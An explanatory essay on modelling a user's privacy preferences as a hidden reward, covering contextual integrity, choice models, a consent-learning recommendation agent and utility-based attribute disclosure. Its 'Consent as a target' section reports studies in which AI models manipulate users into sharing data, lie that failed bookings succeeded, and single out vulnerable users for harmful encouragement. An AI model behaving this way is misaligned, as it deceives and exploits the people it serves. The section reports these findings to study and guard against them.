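# Learning a User's Privacy Preferences as a Hidden Reward Function

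## Privacy choices as evidence of a hidden reward

An AI assistant that acts for a person has to handle that person's data, and people differ in which uses of their data they welcome and which they resent. For example, someone asks an assistant to find a place for lunch, and the assistant asks whether it may send their current location to a restaurant-search service. If it may, the suggestions will be within a few minutes' walk; otherwise they will cover the whole city. Whether the person taps "Allow" or "Don't allow", the assistant gains some evidence about what they want, though it is not obvious how much.

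One way to make the question precise is to suppose that the user has a *privacy reward*, R(C, a), a number that measures how much this user values the agent taking action a in context C, after subtracting the loss of privacy. In the lunch case, a is either sharing the location or withholding it, and C describes the circumstances in which the agent would share it. The notation follows *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposed it for agents that make recommendations in conversation.

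The reward is *latent*, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and it must be inferred from what the user does. Economists call inferring what people value from their choices *revealed preference*. In machine learning, recovering a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The user does not need to have a number in mind. R ranks options and measures how far apart they are, and it is an open question whether a given person's privacy choices are consistent enough to be described by such a function.

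### What goes into the context

Someone who gladly shares their location with a map may object to an advertiser having it, so there is no single answer to how a user feels about sharing their location. Nissenbaum (2004) explained why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, which argued that information should be gathered and shared in ways that fit the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's sharing a diagnosis with a doctor fits the norms of medicine, but passing that diagnosis to an employer violates them.

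A later statement of the theory, by Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five parameters. These make up C. For the lunch request they are:

- the data subject, whom the information is about: the person looking for lunch
- the sender: the assistant
- the recipient: the restaurant-search service
- the information type: current location
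- the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information moves: with the user's consent, say, and for this search only

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Examples include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum illustrates it with a video camera in a public place. People can see the passers-by who see them, but they can't see the person behind the camera. The camera therefore changes the terms of the flow, even though it captures the same information that, as its defenders say, passers-by could see anyway.

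Changing any one parameter produces a new context, where R may take a different value. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. The participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and third-party apps using those inferences than with the platform using them. A reward that depended only on the information could not represent that difference.

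Nissenbaum also insists that a description of a flow is ambiguous unless it covers all five parameters, because different people will fill the gaps differently. This ambiguity can mislead an agent that learns R from behaviour. If a prompt reads only "Allow access to your location?", the user has to imagine the recipient and the terms, and the agent may record the answer under a different context from the one the user had in mind.

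The right place for the *use* of the data is less clear. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, urged a separate parameter for it, and that she is increasingly persuaded. In R(C, a), the agent's own use can instead be part of the action, because ranking restaurants by distance and building a permanent record of someone's movements are different actions, even if both start from the same location reading.

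### What makes the reward positive or negative

The sign of R comes from a different theory, the *privacy calculus*, in which people decide whether to disclose something by weighing the expected benefits against the expected harm to their privacy. *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right* (Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh, 2022) connects this theory to the "calculus of behavior" that Laufer and Wolfe described in 1977. R(C, a) is positive when the benefit to this user outweighs the privacy harm, and negative when the harm is greater. If nearby suggestions are worth 3 units to someone and exposing their location does 2 units of harm, the reward for sharing is +1. For a more guarded user who puts the harm at 5, it is −2.

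Because R is a net figure, a "yes" does not show that the user cares little about the data. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* (Li, Sarathy and Xu, 2010) gives the example of a shopper who urgently needs a spare part for an appliance. The need may override the shopper's fear of what an unfamiliar website will do with their details, especially if few other sellers stock the part. An agent that took the purchase as a sign of indifference to privacy would be wrong when the shopper needed nothing urgently.

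The two theories partly conflict. The privacy calculus treats disclosure as trading some privacy for some benefit. Nissenbaum rejects this view for flows that fit their context. She argues that a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances has not traded away any privacy, because the flow is appropriate. She also allows that the purposes of a context can override the wishes of the individual, as when doctors pass information about a contagious disease to public health officials. R(C, a) therefore uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity but not its standard for judging flows. A user may resent an appropriate flow or welcome one that breaches a sound norm, and R represents only the user's reaction.

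Others doubt that people perform any such calculation. Kezer and colleagues list the main objections: privacy decisions are often automatic or emotional, people lack the information to estimate the downsides, and they rely on mental shortcuts, such as keeping whatever is already in place. These objections weaken the evidence for a hidden reward more than the idea that one exists. A use of someone's data can be good or bad for them on balance whether or not they calculated this. But if their choices don't follow that balance, an observer can't simply infer it from what they choose.

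### From reward to choice

Linking the two takes a *choice model*, a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of choosing each option. The usual one is the logit model. For a choice between sharing and withholding, it is

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b[R(C, share) − R(C, withhold)]))

where exp is the exponential function and b is a positive number that measures how reliably the user's choices follow the reward. At b = 0 the user in effect tosses a coin. As b grows towards infinity the user always takes the better option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes. In between, mistakes are possible, and they are more likely when the two options are close in value than when they are far apart.

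Suppose the user shares their location in 80% of lunch requests, so the odds of sharing are 4 to 1. By the formula, b times the reward gap equals the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. A product of 0 would mean sharing half the time, a product of 1 about 73% of the time, and a product of 3 about 95%. The 80% figure fits a fairly reliable user with a modest preference for sharing (b = 2 and a gap of about 0.69) as well as it fits an erratic user with a strong one (b = 0.5 and a gap of about 2.77).

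The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is easy to overlook because the privacy calculus emphasizes whether R is positive. Suppose an app stops working when the user refuses to share their location. If sharing is worth −1 to them and losing the app is worth −3, they will usually share, even though they dislike it. A high rate of "Allow" shows that the user preferred sharing to the alternative, but unless the alternative was harmless, it doesn't show that sharing was good for them.

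The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) describes two derivations of the logit formula. Luce derived it in 1959 from the principle that the relative odds of two options should not depend on which other options are available. The other derivation, which McFadden completed in 1974, splits the value of each option into a part that the researcher models and a part that the researcher treats as random. The logit formula follows if the person picks the option with the highest total value and the random parts follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) adds a justification from machine learning. Among all the choice patterns that give a user the same average reward, the logit pattern is the most random, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions.

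In McFadden's version, a low b may mean that the user is careless, but it may also mean that the researcher failed to record something that affects the user's choices. A user who shares their location when alone and withholds it when meeting a friend can be consistent and still look erratic to an agent whose C doesn't include whether the user is with someone.

The case for the logit form in particular is weak for yes-or-no requests. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) shows that Luce's principle, stated using differences in value, forces the exponential form only when there are at least three options. With two, any rule in which the odds of sharing rise with the reward gap satisfies the principle. We can still infer from the 80% which option the user favours, but the figure of 1.39 depends partly on the choice of formula.

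With three or more options, the principle constrains what the model can predict, and it can fail. Suppose a user is equally likely to tap "Don't allow" and "Allow once", and a designer adds a third button, "Allow for this session", that the user values exactly as much as "Allow once". The logit model then predicts that each button gets a third of the taps, so adding a near-duplicate reduces refusals from a half to a third. A real user would probably still refuse about half the time. Pitis, who writes about how artificial agents should choose rather than how people do, also warns that the principle fails for similar options.

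### Predicting, estimating and identifying

A record of someone's privacy choices can serve three aims. One is *prediction*, which means forecasting how the user will respond to the next request. If they have allowed 80% of lunchtime requests, an agent can forecast an 80% chance that they will allow the next one, without using any notion of reward.

*Estimation* means working out a reward from limited data and stating how uncertain the result is. Eight acceptances in ten requests give the same best guess as before, 1.39 for b times the gap, but a conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.7, which is too wide to show whether the user prefers to share. With 800 acceptances in 1,000 requests, the interval narrows to roughly 1.2 to 1.5.

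*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, calls a quantity *identified* if the model and unlimited data of the available kind would together leave only one possible value for it. Suppose that every request for a user's health data comes from an advertiser, and that the user always refuses. The user may be guarding the health data or avoiding the advertiser. More requests of this kind would not show which, but a request from a doctor might. Lewbel stresses that identification logically precedes estimation and always depends on a model. In the logit example, unlimited lunch requests would likewise determine the product of b and the reward difference, but not the value of either one.

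Prediction might be enough for an agent that only repeats the same request, but agents that act for people also face new choices. The assistant may find that it could send the restaurant service a neighbourhood instead of an exact position, an option it has never offered the user. Or a task may involve passing the location to a delivery firm, a new recipient and so a new context. Past frequencies for the old request do not cover either case. An estimate of how much the user gains from nearby suggestions, and how much they mind particular recipients, gives the agent at least some basis for deciding.

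Frequencies also don't measure how bad a wrong guess would be, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to act or to interrupt the user with a question. An 80% acceptance rate is compatible with either mild irritation or serious distress in the other cases. In addition, a forecast predicts what the user will tap on a particular screen. If the user tends to accept whatever the screen suggests, the forecast may be excellent but still be a poor guide to what the agent should do when it acts alone, without a screen.

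Calling the learned quantity a reward does not by itself solve these problems. A reward function fitted to lunchtime location requests may extrapolate no better than a table of percentages. But it is a claim about the user that could hold in other situations, so someone could test it there.

### Noise and inconsistency

A user's choices can depart from their reward in two ways that are hard to tell apart in a small sample. One is *noise*, which is random variation around a fixed reward. For example, a user allows location access for a lunch search on Monday, but on Tuesday they are in a hurry and hit the wrong button on an identical request. The logit model accounts for noise through b, and more data makes noise less of a problem because the slips average out to a stable rate.

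*Inconsistency* is a systematic change in choices that depends on a feature assumed not to affect what the user values. Suppose the same user allows 80% of lunch requests when "Allow" is already selected on the screen, and 40% when "Don't allow" is. The pre-selected button is part of the *frame*, the way the screen presents the choice. If the logit model is fitted to each version separately, b times the gap is 1.39 when "Allow" is pre-selected and −0.41 when "Don't allow" is, so the user appears to favour sharing on the first screen and withholding on the second. More data would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

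Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, raise the same problem for language models trained on people's comparisons of answers. They point out that a fixed b treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, whereas effects such as framing and anchoring (the pull of a number or idea that a person met first) distort judgements systematically. They propose lowering b for judgements that look biased, so that those judgements count for less. This limits the effect of the bias but does not describe it. A pre-selected button can make a user who is better off withholding share most of the time. No positive value of b can predict this, because lowering b only moves the predicted choice towards a coin toss.

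Giving different answers on the two screens is inconsistent only if the pre-selected button is irrelevant to what the user values. Some users may take the button as advice from a company they trust, or as a hint about what the service needs to work. For them, the two screens convey different information about the drawbacks and benefits of sharing, so answering them differently is not a mistake.

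## A recommendation agent that learns when it may read past conversations

The notation R(C, a) comes from an August 2025 position paper by Zhang and colleagues on how an agent could learn such a reward. The paper, which reports no experiment, is about chatbots that recommend restaurants or products and could make better recommendations by rereading what the user told them earlier. Zhang and colleagues argue that permission settings suit these agents badly, because users have to decide once, in broad terms, about uses of their data that are hard to foresee. They propose that the agent instead learn what each user accepts, and ask less often as it learns.

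### The learning loop

An action a has two parts: the data it uses, d, and the processing it performs, p. Recommending something based on a person's purchase history is therefore a different action from recommending it based on items they have publicly liked, and it intrudes more on their privacy. The agent can't observe the user's reward function, R, so it holds a belief, P(R | H), which assigns a probability to each possible R given H, the history of their interactions so far.

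The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It works out the context, lists the actions open to it, and tells the user what they involve: which data, who receives them, for how long, and at what risk.
2. The user weighs this up and gives feedback, f. It may be explicit ("Do not use my location for recommendations") or implicit, such as rewording a query to make it less specific.
3. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, P(R | H, f) ∝ P(f | R, C) · P(R | H). A reward function gains probability if it made the feedback likely and loses probability if it made it unlikely.
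4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its belief.

Zhang and colleagues describe the last step as choosing a point on a *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where any further gain in usefulness would reduce privacy. The learned reward determines which point suits this user.

### What the underlying game assumes

The loop's logic comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a human and a robot as players in a game. Both players receive the same payoff, determined by the human's reward function, which only the human sees. The robot starts from a *prior*, a probability for each function the human might have, and the human knows this prior too. Each player then observes the other's actions.

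Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed person is just pursuing their own goals. In the game, the person gains if the robot learns, so they have a reason to teach it. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees a mixed pair will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.02 to show the robot a mixed pair.

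A privacy choice could also be meant to teach the agent. A user might refuse a request they would hardly have minded, so that the agent doesn't make a habit of it.

In the game, the user must know their own reward function, it must stay fixed, and they must share the agent's prior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that a user who could observe their own reward function could simply specify it to the agent. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people can easily articulate their privacy preferences. Their loop also has the agent explain risks that the user may not have known about, which could change what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their optimal solutions have both players follow a coordinated plan, but nobody can program the human to follow it.

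The learning loop only requires the user's feedback to depend on the reward in a way the agent knows. The user does not need to be able to state the reward or intend to teach it to the agent.

### The anniversary dinner

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent could search the user's old conversations for cuisines and restaurants they've mentioned. It explains that this would make the recommendation more personal and asks whether the user is comfortable with it. The user doesn't like the idea of an AI reading their private chats, so they decline and ask for whatever is popular. The agent complies and records that this person is highly sensitive about their conversation history, especially in personal planning. When the same user later wants a quick lunch spot, the agent doesn't search the old chats or ask to.

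Zhang and colleagues present the lunch as the benefit of the method. But it isn't clear that the refusal covered lunch. A user might consider an anniversary private and still be glad if the agent remembered at lunchtime that they can't stand coriander.

For example, suppose the agent considers three reward functions, equally likely at the start. Withholding the chats is worth 0 under all three, and the user answers according to the logit formula with b = 1.

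| Reward function | Reading chats for the anniversary | Reading chats for lunch | Chance of refusing at the anniversary | Belief after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minds both | −2 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.434 |
| B: minds only the anniversary | −2 | +1 | 0.881 | 0.434 |
| C: welcomes both | +1 | +1 | 0.269 | 0.132 |

The refusal lowers the probability of C, but A and B remain equally probable because the refusal was equally likely under both. For lunch, the expected reward of reading the chats is 0.434 × (−2) + 0.434 × 1 + 0.132 × 1 = −0.30. Withholding has a reward of 0, so the agent withholds, even though it now puts the chance that the user would welcome the reading at 57%. A wrong guess would lose twice as much reward as a right one would gain.

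If B is true, the user loses 1 unit at every lunch. Unless they complain, the agent never finds out, because withholding the chats produces no feedback about reading them. Refusals on further anniversaries don't help the agent tell A from B. Each one makes C less probable, brings the probabilities of A and B closer to one half each, and lowers the expected reward for reading the chats at lunch towards −0.5, so the agent favours withholding more strongly.

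How much the agent infers from a refusal also depends on whether it assumes the user is trying to teach it. Suppose it assumes that a user like B, knowing that the agent generalizes, would add "but lunch is fine" half the time. A refusal without that addition is then half as likely under B, so the probability of A rises to 0.55 and the expected reward for lunch drops to −0.66. If the user was only answering the question, the agent has inferred too much from the fact that they didn't mention lunch.

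Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that, in games with a shared payoff, the mistake of reading a user's ordinary behaviour as teaching never works out better than the opposite mistake of taking a teaching user literally. They also compared the two readings on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The literal reading did slightly better even for people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. A model that predicted people's behaviour more accurately could still lead to worse inferences about the reward.

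### When another question is worth asking

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, studied the lunch trap in a general form. A *greedy* algorithm always takes the action that looks best on the evidence so far and never experiments. They call an alternative reward function a *decoy* if the action it ranks highest is inferior under the true reward function and it assigns that action the correct reward. If a decoy exists, the greedy algorithm has some chance, possibly small, of choosing the inferior action forever. If B is true, A is a decoy at lunch, because A ranks withholding highest and both A and B assign withholding a reward of 0.

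This problem comes from the fourth step of the loop, not from the cooperative game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that maximizing the average reward under the current belief is optimal in a "deployment phase", when the robot can expect no more evidence. Before that, the best policy may include actions taken to learn. Zhang and colleagues apply the deployment rule throughout, even while the agent can still ask questions.

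Decision theory has a standard test for whether the agent should ask the user a question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this test for language-model agents. The value of a question is the expected reward of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best action now. The agent should ask if this value exceeds the burden the question places on the user.

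At lunch, the agent's best action without asking the user is to withhold, which is worth 0. If the user would answer truthfully, there is a 0.57 probability that the agent learns reading the chats is worth +1 and reads them. Otherwise it withholds and gets 0, so asking is worth about 0.57. If the answer is as noisy as the anniversary refusal, the value of asking falls to about 0.31, because some users who would welcome the reading say no and a few who would mind say yes.

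So the agent should ask a truthful user if the burden of the interruption is less than 57% of what a willing user gains from a personalized lunch suggestion. For one quick lunch, the burden might well be larger. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, estimated such burdens for customer-service agents with simulated users. They counted one unit of burden per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the total burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. They note that how much attention is worth relative to reward differs from user to user and is unknown in advance, so an agent would have to learn this preference too.

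The comparison changes if the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the penalty for interrupting is 0.8. Asking then loses 0.23 at a single lunch, so an agent that considers one lunch at a time never asks. But the answer is also useful at later lunches, and over 20 lunches a truthful answer is worth about 11. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark that measures how often future uses justify a question. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the unknown preferences worth learning were ones that no single task justified asking about. Agents that considered only the current task acquired 5% of these, while agents that counted future uses acquired 80%. Asking about everything did worse than not asking at all. Wang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the personal information in the answer, and an agent that asks about privacy has particular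 reason to do the same.

Zhang and colleagues reply to the lunch problem that the agent should reopen the conversation when it meets a new context, or when the stakes are high and it is still unsure what the user wants. This is sensible, but it may not work in their own example. The same person's old chats go to the same agent on the same terms at the anniversary and at lunch, so all five parameters of the flow are the same. Only the purpose differs, and that belongs to the processing p, so an agent that looks for novelty in C would find nothing new. Lunch is not a high-stakes occasion either. The value of asking is a better trigger because it depends on how much the answer could improve the agent's choice, and how often.

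Even so, the agent can only weigh the possibilities it was given. Suppose its designers had left out B because they assumed that people are either sensitive about their chat history or not. Starting from even odds between A and C, one refusal would raise the probability of A to 0.77 and bring the expected reward for lunch to −1.30. The agent would be fairly confident without having considered that the user might be like B. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* criticizes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning more generally for replacing the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior.

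### Feedback that is not an answer

Every calculation so far has used the logit formula for P(f | R, C), the probability of the feedback given the reward. The update rule depends on this term, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify it.

The logit formula is a reasonable first guess for a plain yes or no, provided it allows for a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with access to their personal memories and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This is about the rate we would expect if everyone picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time, with independent errors in the two rounds (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

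Implicit signals are much harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps making their queries less specific after the agent has used personal information, the agent can treat this as feedback about privacy. But people also reword queries because the answer was bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied logs of real conversations and counted rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction with the response. In that study, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was right about half the time when it sorted users' messages into five kinds of feedback or none. A stronger model would probably do better, but the text often doesn't contain the reason a user reworded a query.

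Suppose the agent assumes that users who mind its reading old chats reword their next query 60% of the time, and that users who don't mind do so 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, the agent becomes 75% sure that the user minds after one reworded query, and 99.6% sure after five in a row. But if people actually reword because the recommendations are poor, and do so equally often whether or not they mind, the agent grows more certain with each reworded query even though those queries contain no evidence about privacy.

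An ignored suggestion is just as ambiguous. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not consistently prefer personalized answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 39% of comparisons and the one without in 42%. But the result depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answer with memories in 31% of comparisons and the one without in 60%, while with Claude Opus 5 the figures were 48% and 37%. The researchers assigned the models at random, so users' attitudes to privacy are unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, some models used the memories better than others. An agent that treated each rejected answer as a privacy objection would therefore have inferred quite different privacy preferences for similar users.

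In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, a follow-up about household robots, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add signals such as lowering one's voice or turning the robot away. They list ambiguous and noisy feedback as an open challenge and suggest that the agent model its uncertainty about what the user meant. This would slow the false learning in the example above, but the agent would still need evidence to tell which explanation is right, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the user.

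### Consent as a target

An agent can also influence the feedback it learns from. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main challenge for their proposal. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks or for high consent rates, it has an incentive to talk users into sharing. It might learn that exaggerated explanations get more people to agree.

Persuasion can corrupt the belief that the rule in step four relies on, even though the rule itself doesn't reward consent. In the lunch example, a "yes" is about six times as likely from someone who welcomes the reading as from someone who minds it (0.731 against 0.119). If the agent's pitch gets 60% of those who mind to say yes, the true ratio is only about 1.2. An agent that ignores its own influence, or that of a screen designed to steer the choice, would still treat the "yes" as strong evidence that the user welcomes the reading.

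*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 people in which chatbots instructed to seek personal data obtained significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots. Models can also learn to manipulate users without being instructed to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to pick out those users and behaved normally with the rest.

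Zhang and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers could reward the agent for explaining a request well, for example by accurately stating the five parameters of the flow, regardless of the user's answer. They could give it a set of ethical principles and use a second model to flag manipulative language. Testers could also search for manipulative strategies so that developers can train the agent not to use them.

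The experiments by Williams and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second model. When they used a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to steer users away from booking at all. Giving the judge a written constitution did not clearly help. Rewarding good explanations seems more promising, because it removes the agent's incentive to get a yes. But the agent can state every parameter correctly and still play down the risks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a reward for honest communication is an open problem.

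### The preference model as sensitive data

The belief P(R | H) amounts to a record of what a person wants to keep private, and from whom. If it shows that someone shares health data freely except with their employer, anyone who sees it could guess that they have an illness the employer doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method creates this new privacy risk. Their main remedy is to learn and store the model on the user's device. For developers who want to learn from many users, Zhang and colleagues recommend *federated learning*, in which devices send updates to a shared model but keep the raw data, together with *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. They also recommend anonymizing and encrypting anything else that leaves the device.

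These measures protect the stored model, but outsiders can still learn about it from the agent's behaviour. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that outsiders can infer what an agent has retained about its user from the choices it makes on the user's behalf, even without access to the records. The agent's explanations can also reveal private information. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends sharing activity data with a health app "based on your recent searches for diabetes management products", which exposes the condition it has inferred. They suggest that explanations should mention only the type of data involved, such as location history.

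They also want users to be able to inspect the learned model. This could help with the lunch problem, since a user like B who found "never read past conversations" among the agent's conclusions could correct it without waiting to be asked. But a partner or employer who got hold of the phone might be able to read the model too.

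## Sharing personal data for better search results

The rewards in the anniversary example, such as −2 for reading old chats, were made-up numbers. Krause and Horvitz (2008), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy and Personalization*, proposed a way to calculate such numbers for a search engine that can improve its results by using facts about the person searching. In an extended version, *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2010), they score the disclosure of a set A of attributes, such as age group and occupation, by

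F(A) = U(A) − k[I(A) + S(A)]

Here U(A) is how much the search improves, I(A) is the risk that the attributes identify the user, and S(A) is how much people mind sharing them. The weight k, which Krause and Horvitz write as λ, converts loss of privacy into units of benefit. F is a privacy reward in the sense used so far, where the action is disclosing A.

### How benefit and cost grow

The search engine tries to predict which page the user is looking for. U(A) is the expected drop in its uncertainty about that page, measured in bits. If eight pages are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If learning the user's occupation narrows these to two equally likely pages, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, a drop of 2 bits.

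Krause and Horvitz expect an attribute to help less when the engine already has others. This kind of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*. U is submodular if the attributes are statistically independent once we know which page the user wants.

The identification risk, I(A), is the chance that someone who sees A and guesses the most likely person is right. Suppose that half of the possible users are women, and the engine learns the user's gender. Among a billion people, the chance of a correct guess rises from one in a billion to two in a billion, which hardly matters. If the only candidates are one man and one woman, it rises from a half to certainty. The loss of anonymity measured in bits would be the same in both cases, because gender halves the number of candidates. Krause and Horvitz therefore use bits for the benefit but not for the risk.

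The example illustrates *supermodularity*, which means that the same attribute adds more privacy risk when the recipient already knows others. If ten independent yes-or-no attributes together single out one of 1,024 people, the first attribute adds about 0.001 to the chance of a correct guess and the tenth adds 0.5. Krause and Horvitz prove that I is supermodular if the attributes are independent and jointly determine who the user is. The property can fail when attributes overlap, as when someone who already knows a user's postcode learns nothing more from their city.

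S(A) has no such curve. It is the sum of a separate sensitivity, s(a), for each attribute in A.

These shapes also make it practical to search for a good set of attributes. Krause and Horvitz estimated that checking every set of up to eight of their attributes would take 50 years on a desktop computer. But if each added attribute brings less benefit and more privacy loss than the one before, a search that adds or removes one attribute at a time is guaranteed to reach about a third of the best possible score, as long as no score is negative.

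### Setting the weights by survey

Krause and Horvitz calculated U and I from 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers, with 31 attributes for each search. When they picked the most useful attributes first, the benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after 14 attributes. The identification risk rose slowly at first and then faster, as the theory predicts.

The logs contained no decisions about privacy, so the preferences came from a survey of 1,451 people inside Microsoft. Participants rated the sensitivity of individual attributes from 1 to 5. They were most sensitive about whether they were searching during working hours. In a separate question, more than half said they would share each attribute listed if doing so doubled search performance, though only 52.6% would reveal whether they had children.

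The weight k came from linking three sets of figures:

1. Participants rated how sensitive they would be about sharing their location at different levels of detail, from region to full address.
2. They stated how much search would have to improve before they would share information of a given sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz counted a doubling of performance as 1 bit and a fourfold improvement as 2 bits.
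3. The logs showed how much each level of detail, from region to postcode, increased the risk of identification.

The first two gave the median number of bits that people wanted in return for each level of detail. Fitting the identification risks to these medians gave k ≈ 5.12. At that weight, people would want about 0.51 bits in return for a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of being identified, so search would have to improve by about 43%.

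With this weight, the algorithm chose seven attributes, including the user's age group, whether they had made the same search before, and whether it was a workday. Together they gave about 1.4 bits, nearly three quarters of the available benefit, for a score of 0.83. Sharing all demographic attributes scored 0.3. Sharing every topic the user had shown interest in scored −1.73, probably because a full list of interests often identifies a person. The algorithm initially chose occupation, the most useful single attribute, but dropped it because people considered it sensitive and the other attributes made it largely redundant.

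So a small amount of data can bring most of the benefit, at least for this population. But Krause and Horvitz elicited these preferences by asking about hypothetical trades rather than inferring them from behaviour, so the survey can't show whether participants would have accepted the same trades in practice. The single k also describes a median, so it may fit no particular user well. And because participants rated attributes one at a time, the rising privacy cost of combinations comes from the definition of I(A), not from their answers.

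### What single requests leave open

An agent that tries to learn k and the sensitivities from one user's answers to requests can calculate U and I from logs. But if it only requests one attribute at a time, each attribute adds one equation and one new unknown, s(a), and k is also unknown. With 31 attributes, there are 31 equations and 32 unknowns.

For example, a search service knows that a user is one of four people in an office: a man and a woman under 50, and a man and a woman over 50. The chance of guessing who it is starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 with either gender or age group, and reaches 1 with both. Suppose that each attribute alone is worth 0.7 bits to the search and the two together are worth 1.3. From many answers, and with a known b in the logit formula, the agent works out that sharing either attribute has a net reward of +0.2. The privacy cost of each must then be 0.5, but different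 values of k and s(a) could produce it:

| k | Sensitivity of each attribute | Cost of sharing one | Cost of sharing both | Net reward for sharing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.125 | +0.175 |

A system cannot tell these users apart by requesting one attribute at a time, however many requests it makes. But the user with k = 2 would be better off refusing a request for both attributes, while the others would be better off accepting. Guaranteed anonymity would remove all the disutility of sharing for the user with k = 2, but only a quarter of it for the user with k = 0.5.

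An agent can separate the effects of sensitivity and identification by requesting both attributes together. The sensitivities add up, so any penalty for the pair beyond the sum of the two separate penalties comes from identification. In this example, that extra penalty is 0.25k. If it is 0.5, then k is 2 and the sensitivities are 0. An agent that doesn't know b would also need to request the same attribute for searches that it improves by different amounts.

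This works only if the formula has the right form. A user might not care about being identified but object to sharing the pair because a woman under 50 who searches for vitamins may start seeing adverts for baby clothes. The agent would attribute this objection to k and then overestimate how much the user minds sharing every other combination. With more attributes, it could detect the mistake. Three attributes allow seven requests but involve only four unknowns, so the agent can use the remaining answers to test the formula.

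The 2008 version had another weight that balanced identifiability against sensitivity. The user's choices don't determine it separately from k and the sensitivities, but this ambiguity is harmless because all the values that fit the choices give the same F.

### When earlier disclosures change the cost

Suppose the service requests gender for one search and age group for another, and remembers the answers. For the user with k = 2, the first disclosure is still worth +0.2. The second raises the chance of identification from 0.5 to 1, a privacy loss of 1, so it is worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. An agent that had learned a reward of +0.2 for each request in isolation would approve both for a predicted total of +0.4, but the user's actual total would be −0.1.

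The mistake also affects learning. If the order of requests varies, the user will tend to share their age group when that request comes first and withhold it when it comes second. An agent whose C leaves out earlier disclosures will mistake this for noise, just as it would with the user who shares their location only when alone.

Krause and Horvitz largely avoided this problem. Their algorithm chooses one set of attributes in advance, and if the engine always uses the same set, nobody can learn more by combining requests. They note that choosing attributes separately for each search might require fewer on average, but would make it possible to learn more by combining requests. Their survey also described a low-risk case in which the engine used the data for one search and immediately discarded it. When they asked about storage, participants were more sensitive about the engine keeping even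 the topics of the pages they had visited than about sharing their city or birth year.

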